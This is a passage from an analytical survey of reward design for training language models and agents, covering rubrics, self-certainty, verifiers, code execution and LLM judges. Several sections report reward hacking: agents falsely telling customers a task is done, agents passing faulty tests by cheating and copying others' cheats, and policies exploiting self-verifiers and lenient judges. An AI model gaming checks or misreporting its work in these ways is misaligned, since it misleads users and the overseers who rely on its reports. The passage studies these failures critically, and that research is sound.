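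The likely reason is how the rubrics weighted their criteria. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that require the judge to check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Responses grew longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

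Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each configuration only once. No people took part in the comparison without rubrics, so the judges may have undervalued thorough answers. They clearly did not favour longer answers, at least when told to rate conciseness, so a bias towards length depends partly on the developer's instructions. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

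The proposed remedies work at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *DR Tulu* changes them during training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step. This varies the list and makes it harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion missing from the original rubric, such as a requirement to include a warning.

### Verdicts and token-level confidence

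A judge's verdict and a confidence reward both come from a model's probabilities, but they answer different questions. If the policy itself is the judge, its confidence in a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

the probability of writing that response. Its verdict depends on

$$\pi_\theta(\text{"yes"} \mid x, y, R),$$

the probability of approving the response after reading it with a rubric $R$. An original metaphor may be an unlikely choice of words that the model nevertheless rates highly, and a cliché may be likely but earn a poor mark. A rubric can also bring in information that the policy did not use, such as the recommended dose.

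The difference matters less when a model judges its own answers without new information. If it has wrongly learned that the rest of the bicarbonate is safe to give at once, it will state this confidently and then approve its own answer. A vague instruction to pick the better response makes this worse, because the model may choose the response it would be more likely to write. It may still catch slips, such as a missing dose, but its verdict on the false claim only repeats the original error.

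A model that writes its own rubric could also choose trivial criteria and earn an easy reward. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), which has a model write criteria before it answers, warns of this risk. The method also scores each answer against a trusted rubric, which is meant to indirectly bring the model's own criteria closer to that standard.

Self-judging can work when something outside the model corrects it. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a 4B policy that wrote and applied its own rubrics succeeded on 72.3% of tasks in a crafting benchmark, compared with 73.1% when a much larger model, Kimi, did both jobs. Training the policy to write rubrics that matched verified successes and failures raised the policy's success rate to 74.8%. A program can check the outcomes of these tasks, so the policy could learn which of its criteria were good. For an essay or a treatment plan, people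 would have to supply that correction.

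## Rewards anchored outside the model's confidence

That correction can also come from sources other than people. Researchers have built rewards from the words an author wrote next, the output of a program and the probabilities of a different model, all of which come from outside the policy. He, Zuo and colleagues call such rewards external. They call a reward "intrinsic", or internal, if the model alone generates it, through its confidence or the agreement among its answers. They expect external rewards to keep helping as long as there is more text to read or more computation to run.

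### Internal or external?

In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance 3, 7 and 8 to reach 31. Suppose the policy answers 3 × 8 + 7. If Python evaluates the expression, the reward is external. If a second prompt asks the policy itself whether the expression equals 31, the reward is still internal, because nothing outside the policy has checked the answer. He, Zuo and colleagues class this reward as external because checking a sum is easier than finding one, but a policy that takes 3 × 8 to be 25 would reject its own right answer.

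The opposite confusion also occurs, when a paper calls an external reward intrinsic. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) rewards a policy for predicting the next words of a document. It calls this reward "intrinsic" because it needs no annotation, although the policy did not write the document.

It helps to ask separately what outside information a reward uses, and whether the score of a given response can change because the policy's own parameters have changed:

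| Reward | Outside information | Score shifts as the policy trains |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | none | yes |
| Policy checks its own arithmetic | none | yes |
| Program checks the arithmetic | result of the computation | no |
| Exact match with the next words of a text | the text | no |
| Policy's probability for the next word of a text | the text | yes |
| Policy's probability for a reference answer | the reference answer | yes |
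| Probabilities from another, frozen model | what that model has learned | no |

A "no" in the last column means only that the policy cannot alter the scorer. The policy can still learn to exploit the scorer, as Intuitor's did when a frozen copy of the starting model supplied the self-certainty scores.

### Predicting what comes next in a text

In Dong and colleagues' method, the policy reads the start of a passage, reasons about it, and predicts how it continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the real continuation up to the end of some token, and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, a text on electric force contains the phrase "grows with charge size". After "charge", predicting "size" earns 1, while predicting "magnitude" would earn 0, although it means much the same.

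"Reinforcement Pre-Training" trained a 14B reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, to reason before predicting the next token. The training text was 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, and it used only the positions where a smaller model was unsure of the next token. At the hardest positions in held-out text, the trained model predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly. The original model managed 20.4% when it predicted directly but only 1.4% when it reasoned first, so much of the training must have gone into learning how to reason about the next token at all. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro also rose, from 68.9% to 71.1%. After a further round of training with verifiable rewards, the model scored 58.3% on 200 test questions, compared with 52.7% for the original model after the same round.

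Dong and colleagues present the method as a way to use vast amounts of unannotated text. But the text in this experiment was mostly worked solutions to competition problems, so many of the "next tokens" were pieces of a gold solution. They acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on general text, or with a starting model that cannot already reason.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, go further on both points. Their policy writes a thought $c$ before the next token $x_t$ of a document, and the reward is the amount by which the thought makes the real token more likely:

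$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\bar{p}_\phi$ is a slowly updated average of the policy's recent versions, which predicts the token without using a thought. If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is 0.92. If the thought instead makes the policy almost certain of a different token, and the correct token's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.001, the reward is −5.3. Like self-certainty, this reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, but it heavily penalizes confidence in the wrong token. Its average over the true distribution of next tokens equals the reduction in the policy's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy.

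The lag in $\bar{p}_\phi$ can't help prevent reward hacking in the algorithm as Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe it, although they say it does. All the thoughts in a group follow the same text, so they share the same second term, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The update depends only on which thoughts led to better predictions of the real token than the others did.

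They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens of a reasoning dataset, and its average over maths and science benchmarks rose from 34.2% to 43.4%. Ordinary next-token training on the same text gave 35.0%. Ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, which used about as much computation as the first run, gave 38.0%. Academic papers worked nearly as well as the reasoning data, averaging 41.7%. This is better evidence than Dong and colleagues have that the text need not contain model solutions.

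The gains look smaller after the usual later training. With a 12B model from Nvidia, the method raised the average from 42.8% to 61.3%. The versions with and without the method then went through the same fine-tuning and RLVR, which cut the lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. On science questions averaged over four runs, the version without the method scored higher, 66.9% to 64.8%. Much of the early gain was probably ability that any later training would have brought out.

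Another limitation is that the reward depends on predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true, so a misconception that is common in the corpus is rewarded as much as a fact. The reward also partly reflects the author's style, which accounts for much of what makes one word more likely than another.

### The likelihood of a reference answer

Replacing the next token with a reference answer turns this kind of reward into something closer to ordinary supervision. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compare several such rewards. In VeriFree, a method they include, the policy writes its reasoning $z$ and earns the probability it then gives to the reference answer $a^*$:

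$$r = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$$

The reward is the chance that an answer sampled after the model's reasoning would match the reference answer exactly. It therefore agrees on average with an ordinary correctness reward of 1 or 0, but with less noise. Developers still need the reference answer, but they don't need a program to compare answers with it, so these methods are useful where references exist but are hard to match automatically, as with written proofs.

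VeriFree works poorly on long answers because their probabilities are too small to learn from. If a policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. The natural logarithm of that is about −139, which is easy to compare with the answer's log probability after different reasoning.

On competition maths, both versions worked. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct always chose the likeliest token, it reached 56.5% with the probability and 56.8% with its logarithm, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary correctness reward. With random sampling, the logarithm did much worse, at 44.2% compared with 55.4% for the correctness reward. On a collection of proofs, the model learned nothing from the probability reward. The logarithm brought it level with supervised fine-tuning, but did so by cutting its reasoning from about 226 tokens to five, which is only the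 formatting. Training had in effect returned to fine-tuning on the answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues could keep the reasoning long with a length penalty or a KL penalty, but the results were worse. They also measured success on proofs by the likelihood of the one reference proof, which does not measure whether the model's own proofs were valid.

### Verifying one's own answers

He, Zuo and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and kept 1,000 for validation. The policy wrote a solution, then judged it in response to a second prompt, and the verdict was the reward. For comparison, they tested two other sources of reward, length-normalised log-probability and a program that evaluates the expression.

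Self-verification gave clearly higher validation accuracy than the confidence reward at both sizes. Around step 200, the share of verdicts that agreed with the program dropped, which the researchers interpret as the policy trying to exploit its own verifier. The share then recovered and settled above 0.5 while true accuracy kept rising, which they take as a sign that the model was really learning to solve the puzzles.

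An agreement of 0.5 is easy to reach. A verifier that approved every answer would agree with the program exactly as often as the policy was right, so its agreement would rise as the policy improved. The recovery therefore does not establish that the verifier got better. The verifier can't have approved everything throughout, however, because the policy learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every rollout. The rise in true accuracy is the more persuasive result.

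The reward was also fragile. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two verification prompts, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, starting above 60% and ending above 80%. He, Zuo and colleagues conclude that self-verification depends on how well a model follows instructions, and offer the experiment as evidence for external rewards. But the policy did all the checking, so the experiment supports a narrower claim, that a policy's verdict on a specific, easily checked statement can be a far better reward than its confidence.

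Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, apply verification to a much harder task, proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. A proof has no final number to compare, and no program can read it. They found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. So they trained the verifier before they trained the prover:

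1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fundamentally flawed.
2. A model learned to list the problems in a proof and predict the experts' score.
3. A second verifier, also trained on expert ratings, checked whether the listed problems were real. Without it, the first could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons.
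4. The prover learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly, and to assess them honestly.

The prover's reward weights the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the self-assessment describes its faults accurately, but nothing if the self-assessment rates it as correct. This removes the incentive, created by a confidence reward, to present a faulty proof as correct.

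As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the team had to retrain the verifier on the new proofs. The team labeled these proofs by running many independent analyses of each one and having the second verifier check any faults they reported. A proof with confirmed faults got the lowest score reported, and a proof with none got a 1. The last two rounds used no human labels, and in spot checks the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

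Repeating the verifier's analysis is more reliable than relying on a single verdict. If each analysis has a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, and the analyses are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is about 0.1%. Repetition doesn't help if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of flaw.

With a long search over candidate proofs, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier used to train the model. The project needed no reference solutions, but it needed experts to show what a flawed proof looks like. Their judgement is the outside anchor for the reward, and the verifier applied it to far more proofs than they could have read.

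### Running code

Execution supplies an anchor that needs no such teaching. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model invents programming puzzles and solves them, with Python as the referee. The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs them to obtain the output. Suppose the program adds the squares of the even numbers in a list, and the input is 1, 2, 3, 4. The output is 20. From these three pieces the system can build three puzzles:

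- given the program and the input, predict the output;
- given the program and the output, find an input that produces it (here the list 2, 4 would also be right);
- given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

The solver earns a positive reward only for a right answer. The proposer earns one minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. For example, a puzzle that the solver gets right once in eight tries earns the proposer 0.875.

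In R-Zero, a model writes questions and labels them using its own votes, with no external check such as Python. Its labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. Labels produced by running code avoid this problem because Python runs difficult programs as reliably as easy ones.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6% and on six maths benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it included no maths problems. The model's combined average of 50.4% was slightly above the 48.6% of the best comparison model trained on human-written problems. Part of the maths gain probably reflects ability the model already had, because base models often score below what they are capable of, and Alibaba's own instruction-tuned 7B model scored 37.0% in maths. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 3.2 points overall, compared with 4.5 points when trained on human-written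 problems.

The method works only for programs that return the same output every time, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues check by running each one twice. Python also scores only the answer. The Llama model occasionally produced chains of thought that alarmed the researchers enough to call for safety-aware training, and no reward in the system discouraged such reasoning.

Most questions are not written as programs, so they have to be translated into code. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds this step to majority voting. A verifier model turns each rollout's calculations into Python, and a rollout whose answer matches the program's output counts as five votes instead of one. Suppose a wrong answer has 30 of 64 votes, four of them confirmed, and the right answer has 20, twelve of them confirmed. The wrong answer then gets 46 votes and the right answer gets 68, so the right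 answer becomes the label.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.8% on AIME 2024 with this method and 15.8% with plain voting, and using the tool gave better results in all 15 comparisons in the paper's main results. The difference was larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Plain voting lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checking answers with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

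Python executes its instructions correctly, but the translation into code can be wrong. On the maths problems, the verifier was right only about 73% of the time, and discarding every unconfirmed rollout worked less well than giving confirmed ones extra weight. With a verifier of only 0.5B parameters, the labels became less stable than those from plain voting. An accurate translation can also preserve a mistake in the rollout. If a rollout counts each handshake among ten people twice, a faithful program will compute 10 × 9 and confirm the wrong answer of 90.

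### Scores from another model

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, want a reward for open-ended requests, where there is nothing to execute. They have a separate, frozen model $\pi_\phi$ read the response and reward each token by how predictable that model finds it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is in effect a confidence reward that uses another model's confidence. The main scorer was a small Gemma model from Google. The trained models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared their responses. The trained Qwen2.5-0.5B beat its untrained version in 71.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half, compared with 58.0% for RENT's entropy reward.

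In a separate comparison on the same Qwen model, a control scorer with random weights still produced a win rate of 55.8%. Qwen scoring itself gave 63.0%, and the best scorers from other families gave 70.0%. The best scorers from other families improved on self-scoring, but the scorer with random weights achieved nearly a third of their gain over 50%.

Base models benefited most, as they had the most to learn about answering like an assistant. Two models already trained to follow instructions won only 52.5% and 53.3% of comparisons with their earlier versions. The method won only 44.0% of comparisons with the DPO model, although the paper states that it matches DPO.

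The mathematics gives some reason for caution about longer training. For a whole response, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)] = -\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi) - H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The policy can raise it by writing more like the scorer or by becoming less varied. Gorbett and Shirazi argue that an independent scorer prevents a policy from gaming the reward through self-consistency. That is true, but text that is predictable to one language model, such as repetition, is usually predictable to others. They saw no collapse and acknowledge that they did not train for long enough to rule it out.

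A second model can correct the policy only where it does not make the same mistake. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, it will approve a wrong answer on 12%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, finds that models often choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models with shared characteristics agree more, which is a reason to choose a second model from a different family. But more accurate models also agree more on their errors, so two strong models may share many of their remaining mistakes even when different companies built them. Similar training text is a plausible cause, though agreement rates alone cannot establish it.

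### When an external reward loses accuracy

He, Zuo and colleagues argue that the quality of external rewards does not fall as models improve. This is true of a proof checker, provided the formal statement is the intended one, and running a program in Python is an equally dependable way to check what it returns.

A verifier model's error rate can change during training even when its parameters are frozen, because training changes the responses it has to judge. Suppose a verifier accepts correct proofs and one kind of deceptive proof, and rejects everything else. Training on its verdicts raises the probability of both kinds by about the same factor. If the policy starts with 40% correct proofs and 1% deceptive ones on a problem, correct proofs will outnumber deceptive ones by 40 to 1 at the end of training. If it starts with 0.1% correct and 1% deceptive on a harder problem, about 91% of the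 final proofs will be deceptive. The verifier's mistakes therefore do the most damage on the problems that the policy is least able to solve.

DeepSeek repeatedly retrained its verifier to counter this kind of drift, which appears to have worked for competition proofs. But the need for retraining contradicts the general claim, because it shows that the reward degrades when left alone. He, Zuo and colleagues list DeepSeekMath-V2 beside Lean as an example of external verification, but the two need different safeguards. Developers who use Lean have to check the statement once, while those who use a trained verifier have to keep comparing its verdicts with expert judgement on the policy's newest work, where experts also find errors hardest to detect.

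## Agents on long tasks with no automatic check

Even a long proof is a single response that an expert can read from start to finish. An agent that books a flight or repairs a code repository takes dozens or hundreds of actions, and its success depends mostly on what those actions changed.

In the abstract of the Intuitor paper, Zhao and colleagues recommend self-certainty for "autonomous AI systems where verifiable rewards are unavailable", but they tested it on mathematics, short programs and instruction following, where the model writes one response and stops. Jin and colleagues call code agents a natural application for internal rewards, which could filter episodes or provide feedback along the way, but they also tested only single functions. Neither set of experiments shows how a confidence reward works when the model's actions determine what it sees next.

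### What changes over many steps

Feedback often arrives late or not at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, give the example of a web form that appears to go through but doesn't show the agent whether it filled in each field correctly.

Even a reliable score at the end of a task gives little information about which actions were good. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-use agent trained with verifiable rewards that score only the final state of the machine, so all the tokens the agent writes in an episode share one advantage. If an episode has 100 actions, each with an independent 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the task, the agent succeeds 13% of the time. A failed episode contains about two bad actions on average, but the update also makes the other 98 less likely. Over many episodes, training still favors good actions because they appear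 more often in the successes, but learning is slow.

A confidence reward would score each action by how predictable it was, so an agent could raise its reward by staying on pages where the next click is obvious.

Side effects are easy to miss. An agent asked to free disk space may delete the right files but also empty a backup folder, which a check of free space would not detect. A judge that reads the whole episode could detect this, but current judges are poor at such assessments. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how well the actions in successful episodes matched the intent of the task. The best of the strong judges they list scored 58.7%, averaged over the two ratings people had given. A judge that gave every episode the same rating would score 50%.

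Voting is also difficult, because two agents can complete the same task with different clicks in a different order. A program could compare the final states instead, but agents that give up immediately all leave the machine unchanged, so their final states match. If three of eight rollouts do nothing and the other five finish the task, each with a slightly different file name, a vote on exact final states rewards the three that did nothing.

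### Learning what actions do

Zhang and colleagues train the model on the results of actions, so they don't need a reward. At each step of an expert demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, carries them out and records what happens, such as the error message that follows an invalid date.

These records have two uses. In *implicit world modelling*, the policy learns to predict the state that follows an action, then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, such as that a $30 shirt exceeds the shopper's $20 budget. The policy then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

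Both methods beat training on demonstrations alone for all three models in all eight environments. These are some of the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

| Environment | Demonstrations only | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
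| WebArena-Lite (realistic websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

One comparison shows that the consequences themselves matter. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Models trained on consequences needed only an eighth of the demonstrations to beat ordinary training on all of them. They also still performed better after further training using GRPO with verifiable rewards in three environments.

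The method still depends on people to show what a good action is. An agent can learn what a click does by seeing the next page, but it needs the demonstrations to learn that the click was the right one. Self-reflection also assumes the expert's action was better than the alternatives. When an alternative would have worked equally well, the model has to invent a reason to reject it, which may be why trying very many alternatives brought diminishing returns.

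### When a judge approves failures

Reinforcement learning requires judging the agent's own episodes, and developers increasingly use a model to do this after each episode ends. Suppose an agent succeeds at 20% of its tasks, and the judge accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 100 episodes, the judge accepts 19 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures, so only 19 of the 35 rewarded episodes (54%) are successes.

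A judge's *precision*, the share of the attempts it approves that actually succeeded, depends on the agent as well as the judge. The same judge has a precision of 83% for an agent that succeeds half the time and 20% for one that succeeds 5% of the time, so its approval is least reliable on the hardest tasks.

Low precision does not by itself prevent learning. In the example, a success earns 0.95 on average and a failure 0.20, so training still favours success if the errors are random. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, correct the judge's verdict $\tilde{r}$, which is 1 or 0, with

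$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r}-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-},$$

where $e_-$ is the share of failures the judge accepts and $e_+$ the share of successes it rejects. An accepted episode in the example would earn 1.07 and a rejected one −0.27, which average out to exactly 1 for real successes and 0 for real failures.

They trained an open computer-use model, UI-TARS, with PPO. The judge, a 7B model, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The success rates, in per cent, for models trained separately on each operating system were:

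| Benchmark | Before training | Raw verdicts | Corrected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 |

The method still needs labels, because estimating the error rates took a separate set of tasks with known outcomes. The benefit of the correction is also hard to explain, because it shifts and rescales all the rewards in the same way. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference to policy-gradient methods in expectation. GRPO would cancel the correction completely. The gain may come from better-sized updates, or partly from chance.

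Such a formula cannot correct errors that follow a pattern, and the errors of current judges follow one. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 computer-use episodes that people had labelled. The models wrongly accepted three times as many episodes as they wrongly rejected. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91% of successes and 11% of failures. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time, about 67% of the episodes this judge accepts would be successes. On a harder subset, drawn mostly from episodes on which the annotators had disagreed, it accepted 70% of successes and 30% of failures, which would lower that share to 37%. A majority vote of three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because judges tend to fail on the same episodes.

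### Training on judged episodes

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare judges with the rule-based checks they would replace. Their own judge, a 9B model, writes a timeline of the episode, then picks screenshots to examine one at a time before giving a graded score. They trained two agents with GRPO on OSWorld tasks in three areas, with 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each, and measured success on the test tasks with the rule-based checks.

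The table also shows how far the pass rate of the second agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, rose over 75 training steps according to the reward and according to the rules:

| Reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B | Rise by the reward (points) | Rise by the rules (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 22.9% | 30.2% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 30.1 | 5.1 |
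| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 7.9 | 5.0 |

Agents trained with SeekJudge beat those trained with the rules on test tasks by an average of 3.3 points, nearly three times the standard error. The rule-trained agents did better on the training tasks, so they may have learned habits that suited those few tasks. But SeekJudge relied partly on the rules, because Wan and colleagues fitted its scoring formula using about 1,000 rollouts labelled by the rules. In the one setting where they left these rollouts out, test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% achieved with the rules.

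Training can make a judge less reliable, as it did with CUAJudge. The judge's pass rate for Qwen3-VL-8B's episodes was 7.4 points below the rules' pass rate at the start of training and 17.7 points above it at the end. A developer who checked the judge only before training would have thought it strict. Some of the disputed episodes may be real successes, since rules also make mistakes. When a different judge disagreed with the rules on 71 episodes from another dataset, a person who did not know which verdict was which agreed with the judge on 48. But mistakes in the rules do not readily explain why the difference in pass rates shifted by 25 points during training.

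More accurate judges seem to produce better agents. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured judges against human labels on 931 smartphone episodes, then used some of those judges to train agents. The ranking of the agents by performance matched the ranking of their judges by accuracy.

An agent can also judge its own work. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the model to judge finished episodes, a task on which it had an F1 score of 83.8. The developers inspected rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of hacking. They argue that a wrongly approved episode still contains many correct steps, and that rewarding those helps more than rewarding the mistakes hurts. This argument is reasonable for the steps in the middle, but a wrongly approved episode often ends with the agent declaring success, and training rewards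 that step too.

Judges that score individual steps could assign credit more accurately, but the results so far conflict. When Wan and colleagues added a score for each step to the episode's score, the change in test success ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points, with no consistent gain. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) reports that a different way of grouping and scoring steps beat GRPO with an outcome-only reward by 4.1 points, averaged over three runs.

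### Tasks that agents set themselves

Absolute Zero could get the answers to its invented puzzles from Python, but computer-use tasks invented by an agent come with no such answers. *CUARewardBench* (2025) notes that writing a verification script for every task is too expensive for large-scale training, so a learned judge has to decide whether the agent succeeded. The judge in a system called SEAgent does this and also identifies the first wrong step in an episode. Wan and colleagues quote a precision of 71.2% for it on a benchmark of web episodes.

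A mistaken judge can also distort the choice of tasks. Absolute Zero's proposer reward favours tasks that are hard but solvable. Suppose the judge from the earlier example supplied the success rates for this reward, with eight attempts per task. It would accept 20% of the attempts at an impossible task, so the task would look hard but solvable and earn the proposer about 0.63 on average. A task that the agent really solves half the time would earn only 0.42. The proposer would learn to set impossible tasks, and the agent would learn to produce failed attempts that the judge accepts.

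### Declaring success early

Agents already falsely claim success without any such training. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service episodes from eight families of models. A database showed whether the agent had done what the customer asked. In 45% of failed airline episodes and 47% of failed retail ones, the agent told the customer that it had completed the action. These false claims occurred in about a tenth of all episodes in those two areas. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, agents made such claims in only 3% of failed episodes. Advani suggests that independent checking discourages false claims, but the areas differ in other ways too.

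Judge models are poor at catching agents' false claims of success. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language raised the judges' scores whether or not the agent had succeeded. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that changing which screenshots a judge saw altered its accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts.

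A reward from such a judge would encourage agents to stop early and sound certain. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. It would be useful for monitoring but would make a poor reward, because a policy could learn to avoid the words that affect its score.

### Guessing when it should ask

Suppose a customer wants to cancel a booking, and the agent is 60% sure which of two bookings they mean. With the judge from the earlier example, cancelling the likelier one gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.65. If the episode ends when the agent asks which booking to cancel, the task is unfinished and the reward is at most 0.20. Even a perfectly calibrated agent may therefore learn to guess, because the reward doesn't encourage it to act on its uncertainty.

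Verifiable rewards can create the same incentive. In the customer-service benchmark, an agent scores 0 if it ends by asking "shall I proceed?" or falsely claims to have finished. The incentive reverses if the training environment includes a simulated customer who answers. An agent that asks first and then cancels the right booking would then earn 0.95, if the judge does not penalise the extra step.

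Developers can also stop rewarding lucky guesses. Sun and colleagues told annotators and judges to fail any answer that the agent had not obtained or verified through the environment, even if it was correct. But the judges may not apply this rule reliably, because they rely heavily on the agent's own account.

### Agents that copy one another's shortcuts

Agents that work in groups can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test checked for a wrong value, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass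 the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

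Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Both approval and seeing a method that works therefore affect whether agents cheat. A warning from an honest agent cut cheating to 20% when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record marked it as accepted.

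The effect had limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

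These results suggest that rewards based on agreement can fail when agents see one another's work. If 16 agents work separately and each has a 7% chance of cheating, cheating will almost never win a majority vote. If all 16 have seen an accepted cheat and 94% copy it, the vote will almost always reward cheating, and agreement will measure how far the cheat has spread. Developers can avoid this by collecting the votes before agents see one another's work.

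Vaid did not test any reward based on votes or confidence. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the experiments show what agents do after reading a record, not what they learn from training on it. Vaid leaves open whether training on accepted cheats would cause lasting misbehaviour. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

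Some evidence of similar spread comes from outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that cheating spread among the agents through a shared library. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about a case where agents shared exploits on a message board, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that did find it may have been unusually ready to copy what they read.
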